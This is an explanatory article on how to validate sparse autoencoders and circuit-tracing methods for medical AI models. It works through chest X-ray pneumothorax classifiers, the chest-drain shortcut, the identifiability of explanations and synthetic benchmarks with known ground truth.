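# Validating sparse autoencoders and circuit methods in medical AI when the true mechanism is unknown

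## What do sparse autoencoders and circuit methods look for inside a clinical model?

Sparse autoencoders and circuit methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network arrives at an answer by examining the numbers inside it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to name. Circuit methods trace which parts of a network produce a particular output. Researchers developed much of this work on language models, and since about 2024 they have applied it to models that interpret X-rays, tissue slides, heart tracings and clinical notes.

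Sparse autoencoders and circuit methods are appealing in medicine because a doctor who acts on a model's output would like to know whether it rests on the disease or on something incidental to it. But the methods are hard to check there because nobody knows exactly how a clinical model computes its answer, and for many diseases nobody fully understands the biology either.

### A chest X-ray model and its activations

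Many recent medical imaging systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a large amount of general data and then adapted to particular tasks. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RayDINO, trained on 840,000 chest X-rays without diagnostic labels. RayDINO turns each X-ray into a list of 1,024 numbers. Small add-on networks use that list to detect diseases, outline organs or draft reports, while RayDINO stays unchanged.

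A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, unlike its weights, which training fixes and which stay the same for every patient. Every layer has activations, and the list that comes out at the end is called an embedding.

Suppose a hospital wants to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking between the lung and the chest wall. The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and reports a pneumothorax if the total is high enough. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of this kind on embeddings from eight foundation models. Anyone can inspect the weights, but the numbers they multiply are unlabeled. If the 417th number has a large weight, it might track the thin visible edge of a collapsed lung, or it might track a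 chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the collapse, which would give the classifier a shortcut to the right answer.

### Why single units are hard to interpret

The 1,024 numbers are hard to interpret one by one because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. It does this by giving each property a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

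Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They gave a network five artificial properties to store in two numbers. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more properties, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

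Features that overlap can interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two properties share one number. The first property adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the result looks the same as an image with neither. If two findings each appeared independently in 5% of X-rays, both would appear in one X-ray out of 400. Sharing a number therefore causes few errors when findings are rare, as many medical findings are.

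It is still a hypothesis that any given clinical model stores its findings this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Finding units that respond to more than one property doesn't settle the question. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes every unit respond to both properties, even though the directions still don't overlap.

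### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to do this, after the clinical model is finished and without altering it. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list z, and the decoder uses z to rebuild x. In the form that Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used on chest X-rays, with the symbols simplified:

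z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The matching column of D is that latent's direction, the pattern it contributes to the rebuilt vector x̂. Renzulli and colleagues used an SAE with 8,192 latents, 16 times the 512 numbers in each embedding.

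With so many latents, rebuilding x would be easy if all of them could be active at once, and the result would be no more readable than the original. So training also enforces sparsity. The classic way is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' activations to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ sets how much error the designer will accept in exchange for fewer or weaker latents. The penalty also shrinks activations below their proper size, even when it doesn't change which latents are active. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input, so a normal X-ray gets as many latents as one with many abnormalities. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so k is an average and a complicated image can use more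 latents.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Let an activation vector have three numbers instead of 1,024, say x = (3.1, 4.0, 2.9), and let the SAE have five latents and an offset b of zero. The encoder's sums for the five latents come out at 5, 3, −0.4, −1.2 and −2. ReLU sets the last three to zero, which leaves two active latents. If their directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the decoder computes

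5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 3)

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in both the first and third positions, so the squared error is 0.02. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (5 + 3) = 0.08, and the loss is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. Training computes this loss over many thousands of inputs and adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the average.

The usual measure of success is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

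where x̄ is the average activation vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than giving the average every time. If the error averaged 0.02 across all X-rays and the activations lay at an average squared distance of 2 from their mean, the score would be 0.99.

### How a latent gets its name

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered latents, which researchers then have to match to clinical findings. The most direct way to name a latent is to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) collected the top ten X-rays for each candidate latent, together with the radiologists' reports. If all ten showed a collapsed lung, "pneumothorax" would be the natural label.

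If a dataset already has diagnostic labels, researchers can correlate them with the latents' activations. Renzulli and colleagues did this for every latent and every label, then measured whether each latent's correlations were concentrated on one label or spread over many. This method takes little work, but it can only find concepts that somebody has already labelled.

When there are thousands of latents to name, researchers commonly have a language model do it. Renzulli and colleagues showed MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, the X-rays that most activated a latent and asked it what they had in common. They then scored how well MedGemma could use that description to sort a new mix of activating and non-activating images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) chose the five least similar images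 from a latent's top twenty, which makes the name less likely to rest on near-duplicates.

A latent's name can combine several findings. *MedSAE* names one latent "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place", which covers a disease, a complication (air under the skin) and hospital equipment. The description may well fit the images, but it doesn't show which of the three the latent responds to.

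This is also why we should keep the word "latent". Much of the literature calls these units "features", the same word it uses for the properties that the clinical model itself represents. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" because researchers still have to show that the units match those properties.

### From parts to circuits

An SAE describes the activity at one point in a network, while a circuit is a claim that a subset of the model's components and connections works together to produce a particular behaviour. In the pneumothorax model, a circuit might run from components that respond to fine lines, through others that respond to a lung border in the wrong place, to the final score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers usually test whether such a subset is sufficient for the behaviour, without claiming it is the smallest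 sufficient one. They choose the subset by disturbing components one at a time and keeping those that affect the behaviour.

**Ablation** removes a component by overwriting its activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and running the rest of the model as usual. In the example above, suppose the pneumothorax classifier has weights 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The first latent contributes 5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 5.0 to the score, and the second contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Setting the first latent to zero lowers the score by 5.0.

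**Activation patching** copies a model's internal activity from its run on one input into its run on another. *PatchLens* (2026), which tries to explain the technique to non-experts, uses two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one internal activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark it is. For the X-ray model, the pair might be images of one patient before and after the lung has re-expanded. Copying activity from the collapsed-lung run into the healthy run tests whether that activity is enough to produce the diagnosis, and copying in the other direction tests whether the diagnosis depends on it. Clean pairs are much harder to find for X-rays than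 for sentences, because two X-rays of the same patient also differ in posture, exposure and equipment.

**Steering** raises or lowers a latent to change the output in a predicted way. The researcher adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector, then runs the rest of the model. Raising the first latent in the example from 5 to 7 adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the vector and 2.0 to the score.

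**An attribution graph** shows a model's computation on a single input as a network of nodes joined by arrows. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activity at one point. The nodes are the active latents, the pieces of the input, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the transcoders miss. The weight of an arrow is the activation of the latent at its start multiplied by the strength of its connection to the node at its end. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning step removes those with little influence on the output. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why attention moved information from one part of the input to another.

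### Where researchers have applied the methods

A good deal of this work is in radiology. Besides the studies of chest X-rays and Wesp and colleagues' work on CT and MRI, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to a model that handles both images and text. *PSF-Med* (2026) analyzes MedGemma using an SAE that others had trained on the general-purpose model MedGemma is built on. Renzulli and colleagues cite earlier work on pathology slides and melanoma detection. For electrocardiograms (ECGs), *CADENCE* (2026) trains a BatchTopK SAE on one foundation model, and *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) compares SAEs across six. Metzger, Patil and colleagues' *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) surveys the uses for clinical text, including medical coding,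 which assigns standard codes to patients' records.

### An output that looks like an explanation

The three-number example also shows what is missing. A different SAE could rebuild the same activation vector from other directions:

| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active directions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Activations | 5 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
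| Rebuilt vector | (3, 4, 3) | (3, 4, 3) |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contributions to the pneumothorax score | 5.0 and 0.6 | 3.0 and 2.6 |

The two dictionaries have identical loss, but the first attributes nearly the whole score to one latent, while the second divides it almost evenly between two. Ablation would not distinguish them, because removing a latent from either dictionary lowers the score by exactly the predicted amount.

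A real SAE has to fit many thousands of X-rays with one set of directions. This rules out a great many alternatives, but the set it learns may still be wrong. Shi and colleagues state that better reconstruction and greater sparsity do not establish that a learned dictionary matches the one underlying the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a real network has no list of true features to compare the dictionary with.

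The later steps have the same problem and add to it. A language model asked for the common theme of ten X-rays will usually supply one. An attribution graph reproduces the model's output exactly on the input it was built for, but only because error terms make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement model may still use different mechanisms from the original. Metzger and colleagues accordingly class SAEs as tools for auditing, not for clinical validation. A radiologist who used these methods on the pneumothorax model would get named latents, a measured effect for each and a diagram connecting them, whether or not they correctly described how the model works.

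## What would a correct explanation of a clinical model be correct about?

The "true mechanism" behind a pneumothorax score could mean three things. The model mechanism is the computation that turns the X-ray into the score. The radiologist's reasoning often starts from a thin white line where the edge of the lung has separated from the chest wall. The disease mechanism is the air leak that let the lung collapse. An explanation can be correct about one of these without being correct about the other two.

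Sparse autoencoders and circuit methods are meant to describe the model's mechanism, so they should be judged on faithfulness. Researchers use a separate term, plausibility, for how convincing a doctor finds the result. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that neither property guarantees the other. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can mislead people into believing that a model follows a rationale when it doesn't.

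The same choice came up earlier with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among a model's inputs. There are two main ways to compute them, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between them depends on whether the user wants an explanation that is faithful to the model or to the data. In the paper's examples, one method worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

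### The classifier that reads the chest drain

The chest drain is a real case in which the three targets differ. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a standard chest X-ray classifier. Many of the pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains and found one in 80% of them.

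The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the classifier did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

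*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap, 0.85 against 0.77, with a different dataset and newly trained classifiers. These gaps don't quite prove that the classifiers rely on the drain, because patients with drains might also have larger collapses that are easier to see.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a classifier on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. They then tested it only on X-rays where the drain was misleading, which showed either pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In about three-quarters of pairs containing one X-ray of each kind, the classifier gave the higher score to the one with a drain and no pneumothorax.

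Suppose an SAE trained on this pneumothorax classifier had a latent for chest drains, and ablation showed that the latent accounted for most of the score. Explaining the score by the presence of a drain would then be faithful to the model. A radiologist would reject this as a way to diagnose pneumothorax, and it would also be wrong about the biology, because a drain treats the condition rather than causing it. The hospital needs to know about these disagreements. An explanation that pointed to the edge of the lung would satisfy the radiologist and fit the biology, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on drains.

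*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls judging explanations by human agreement the pitfall of plausibility. If a model reasons in a way that people don't, a metric based on human agreement will give a faithful explanation of it an unfairly low score. Disagreement with radiologists isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because a method that produced nonsense would also disagree with them.

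In both datasets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used, software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict what radiologists wrote, which is an indirect record of what was happening in the patient's chest.

### Is the model's mechanism really unknown?

In one sense, the model's mechanism is completely known, because a developer with access to the classifier can read every weight, record every activation, and rerun any X-ray with any activation changed. Physiologists have no comparable access to a patient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that this access puts interpretability in a better position than other sciences.

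The full list of weights and operations is a correct description of the classifier, but one that nobody can understand. People want a much shorter description, but many shorter descriptions may fit equally well, and we lack a reason to prefer one of them. Statisticians would call this a problem of identifiability. An answer is identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, leaves only one possibility.

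In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual criteria for a good explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and then check whether either is true.

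The network was small enough for the team to list every possible circuit. They ran each one with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 valid readings per circuit on average.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could be carrying out their steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score on this causal test didn't show which algorithm the network used.

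The totals partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues counted. They counted the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation, so two "incompatible" explanations could describe the same logic. The number to expect in a clinical model is also hard to predict. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, but training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number. A somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

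*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternative circuits in real models as well, more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. If that holds for clinical models, explanations will be least likely to be unique in borderline cases, where a doctor might most want an explanation.

SAEs have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They mainly used SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

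One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert latents from a larger SAE into it. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added something the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates something already there. Experiments found both kinds of latent. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768, so the smaller SAE was missing information and not just describing it more coarsely.

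To test whether latents were atomic, the team trained a second SAE on the first SAE's latent directions. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown was partial.

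Sparsity helps explain why latents combine. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them. An SAE with room for nine could give every combination its own latent, so a blue square would activate only one. The second dictionary is sparser even though it contains no new information. The same pressure could affect an SAE trained on chest X-rays. If 80% of collapsed lungs come with a drain, one latent for "pneumothorax with drain" is sparser than separate latents for the disease and the drain. That would be a problem for an auditor, who wants to see the two separately.

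### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Many researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues themselves mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has a single natural decomposition, and argues for judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

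How well this reply works depends on the question. If a hospital wants to know how much the score would fall if the drain were missing from the image, it can use any faithful explanation, because all of them must predict the same fall. But if a developer deletes a latent to remove the shortcut, the classifier may still use the drain if another part of the network can do the same job. An explanation that named only the deleted latent would then have misled the developer.

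*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this dependence explicit. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that predicts the answers to a chosen set of questions about the network, including questions about what would happen after an intervention. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

where D measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. Whether this is so depends on the questions and the permitted candidates as well as on the network. If some candidate already answers every question perfectly, dropping questions can never reduce the number of perfect candidates. Adding questions can. The two dictionaries that rebuilt the same activation vector in the earlier example made equally good predictions about ablation on one X-ray, but a second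 X-ray might separate them.

The paper also argues that even people who care only about usefulness need to compare benchmark results with those from something like a randomized network, because a spurious explanation can do well on a practical benchmark too. Anyone who believes there is one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. When the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

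### Five claims, from activations to patients

"The SAE found a drain latent" could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience, which has had the same trouble with brains, to separate the steps from observing something in a network to explaining how the network works. Their distinctions give a ladder of five claims:

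| Claim | What it would mean for the pneumothorax classifier |
|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations reveal whether the X-ray shows a drain. |
| The model uses it | Changing that information changes the pneumothorax score. |
| It plays a stated role | A particular latent detects drains, as opposed to tubes in general, and raises the score when it finds one. |
| The roles form a stated organisation | Latents for tube edges feed the drain latent, whose effect adds to that of a separate path from the lung border. |
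| The same structure holds in patients | The relationships inside the model match relationships in the disease. |

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Similarly, researchers can decode what a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but Hu and colleagues cite work showing that only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorize what they see.

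Kina and Petersen's classifier falls somewhere in between. After training, they adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. Suppose 75% of the training X-rays with drains showed a pneumothorax (odds of 3 to 1), and 25% of those without drains did (odds of 1 to 3). The adjustment divides each patient's odds by their group's odds. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which become 0.5, or a score of 0.33. A patient with no drain and a score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 3, or a score of 0.75, so this patient now ranks above the one with the drain.

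This adjustment raised the AUC on the misleading X-rays from 0.23 to 0.73 without changing the network. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network still represented diagnostic features and that its final classification layers were the main problem. The adjustment used only the final score and the drain status, so the score must have contained some information about the disease beyond the drain status. Otherwise the AUC would have been near 0.5. The explanation that the classifier relies on the drain is therefore true but incomplete. The other information might come from the lung or from a second shortcut.

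Disturbing part of a model and seeing an effect can show that the model uses that part, but not what the part does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary loss. The sudden change also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates the region's contribution. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists similar worries about activation patching. Researchers who use it often assume that they have covered every causal pathway and that the patch hasn't activated a dormant one. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed role in advance, then predicting what should and shouldn't change after an intervention. For example, a latent for chest drains should respond to a drain on either side of the chest but not to a feeding tube.

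Researchers cannot always learn how the parts of a system work together by disturbing them one at a time. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could keep the plan going and restore it in the other. Likewise, researchers would have to disturb a drain path and a lung-border path separately and then together to find out whether their effects add up or the paths back each other up.

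Hu and colleagues don't intend their principles as a checklist to complete in order. Later results can show that the original unit of study was the wrong one. For example, separately trained SAEs can learn different individual latents that occupy the same larger subspaces.

**From the model to patients.** The first four claims belong to what Hu and colleagues call within-model discovery, and the last to beyond-model discovery. A network may predict its training data through a computation unlike the process that produced the data. A mechanism found inside it is therefore only a hypothesis about the outside world, and testing it requires independent evidence, such as new datasets, experiments or measurements. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2019) makes the related argument that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is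 a lack of evidence connecting the two, not the model's complexity.

A complete and faithful account of the drain circuit could establish all four claims about the classifier. It would also reflect the fact that doctors in hospitals put drains into patients with collapsed lungs, but it would not explain why lungs collapse.

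## How well do the methods recover mechanisms that were built in and are therefore known?

Because the true mechanism of a clinical model is unknown, researchers can test SAEs and circuit methods on proxy tasks, which are systems whose mechanism they built themselves. They choose the directions that make up some artificial activations, or write the program that a small network runs, and then check whether the method finds what they put in.

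Testing methods on built-in mechanisms implicitly assumes that the results carry over to systems whose mechanisms nobody designed. This assumption is easier to defend for failures than for successes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls its benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails on data designed to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real network. A success shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold. Even the argument from failure requires the artificial system to be no harder to analyze than the real one, which isn't always true.

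### 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers each. They drew 3,200 directions at random and built every vector as

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here fᵢ is a direction of length one, bᵢ is 1 if that direction is present and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. On average about 20 directions were present at once. The data followed the superposition hypothesis exactly, and the directions occurred independently. The team also set the SAEs' number of latents to 3,200 and the target number of active latents to 20, using information that nobody has about a real model.

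They trained four sparse autoencoder designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold that it must pass to count as active. Matryoshka trains the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

To measure recovery, the team took each true direction and found the latent direction dⱼ closest to it:

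recovery(fᵢ) = the largest value, over all latents j, of (fᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 100 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.1 or 0.2 of zero.

In the simpler version of the experiment, every direction was present in 0.625% of the vectors. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for instance, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's rigid limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

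In the more realistic version, the directions' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 vectors for the most common to 1 in 316,000 for the rarest, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, so explained variance alone would not have shown which design recovered more.

TopK's lead may not mean much in practice. When the team compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on activations from a real language model, TopK looked no more convincing than the other designs. The team calls TopK's earlier success an artifact of the simplified setup.

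### Why an SAE has little reason to learn a rare finding

In the second version, almost all the directions that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. To see what this could mean in medicine, suppose that findings in RayDINO's 840,000 training X-rays had the same range of frequencies, and that an SAE recovered them strictly in order from most to least common.

| How often the finding appears | X-rays out of 840,000 | Place in the experiment's range |
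|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 53,000 | Most common direction |
| 1 in 35 | 24,000 | Cutoff for an SAE that recovers 8% |
| 1 in 1,100 | 750 | Cutoff for an SAE that recovers 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84 | Recovered by neither |
| 1 in 316,000 | 3 | Rarest direction |

This happens because the reconstruction loss is an average over all inputs. If an SAE misses a direction entirely, the loss rises by roughly the direction's squared strength multiplied by how often it appears. In the experiment's long-tailed data, the rarer half of the directions together account for only about 0.7% of the variance, so an SAE could miss all 1,600 of them and lose less than 0.01 of explained variance.

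The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary of limited size. A finding present in 5% of X-rays appears in 42,000 of them, 500 times as many as a finding present in 1 in 10,000. Because the loss squares the error, the rare finding would have to be about 22 times as strong in the activations to contribute as much to the loss. Training for longer doesn't change this ratio. Training on a larger share of X-rays with the rare finding would change it, but someone would already have to know which X-rays have the finding.

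These figures are inferred rather than measured, since nobody knows how often a clinical model's internal properties are active. A rare disease might also show up through more common properties that the SAE does learn, such as a shadow or a displaced line. Even so, the lack of an SAE latent for a rare disease is very weak evidence that the clinical model doesn't represent that disease.

### What the theory says about recovery

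Experiments with four designs do not establish whether a better design would succeed. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the best possible solution for a simplified SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They assumed that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Under this assumption, even the best solution can misidentify which features are present.

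In one example, three features, which we can think of as findings on an X-ray, have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The model represents them with only two numbers. The first feature has its own number, and the other two share the second with opposite signs, so the activations are 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. From these, the SAE computes strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest finding has shrunk by four-fifths, the third has vanished, and the first now looks the most important. The reconstruction is still perfect, because these strengths reproduce exactly the two activations the SAE received.

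All three of the SAE's directions are also correct, so it would get a perfect score on the cosine test. But it is wrong about which findings this X-ray contains, which is what matters to a doctor.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover the features fully as the probability that any given feature is absent approaches 1. The solution is also unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features. At that extreme, an input almost never contains two features at once, so features don't cancel each other out. This is a demanding condition. With 200 independent findings, each absent from 99% of X-rays, about 60% of X-rays would still show two or more. If each were absent from 99.9%, the figure would be about 2%. A patient in intensive care can easily have a breathing tube, a central line, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart on the same image.

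Rarity helps recovery in this theory but hurt it in the experiment with long-tailed frequencies. The results differ because every feature in the theory is equally rare, so the SAE has no common features to favor. Real findings vary widely in how rare they are, and the theorems don't cover that case.

### Correlated and nested features

Medical findings can depend on one another. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest, is by definition a pneumothorax. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench includes both kinds of dependence. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is and siblings are never active together.

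The benchmark used SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the expectation that a real model has more features than any SAE has latents. It treated each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matched best and scored it by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

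Matryoshka, the best SAE design, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them. The SAE's score also overstates how well it recovers the features, because it averages over latents and so leaves out the 12,000 or more features that had no latent of their own.

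Reconstruction was again a poor guide to latent quality. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, had the best explained variance but poor latents. Packing the features into fewer dimensions raised the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs but worsened their recovery, because they were fitting the accidental overlaps between feature directions.

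Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen there, including the Matryoshka result, the gap between SAEs and supervised classifiers, and the near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. This is reasonable evidence for language models, though the patterns were known before the benchmark existed. They acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate, and that there may be "unknown unknowns" they haven't simulated.

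Rankings of SAE designs don't always carry over, even between two studies of the same artificial data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the worst recovery, with an average best cosine of 0.31 at 20 active latents, and TopK had the best, with 0.64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used different training settings and scores, and did not test TopK. A hospital that chose an SAE design based on either ranking would risk choosing poorly.

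### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can build a known circuit into a model by writing the program it runs, which is the equivalent of choosing the directions. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes how this approach developed. The programming language RASP expresses algorithms in steps that can be carried out by a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A compiler called Tracr turns a RASP program directly into a transformer's weights. The circuit is then known with certainty, but the weights look unlike anything that training produces. InterpBench, from 2024, addresses this by training a new transformer to carry out the same computation in the same circuit, which gives it more natural weights.

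A circuit method scores every connection in a network, and the AUC measures how well those scores separate the true circuit's connections from the rest. Tan and colleagues trained a network on examples of known circuits to identify which connections belong to a circuit. Its median AUC was 0.946 on 16 networks held out from training. A second method, which they fitted separately to each network, reached 0.950.

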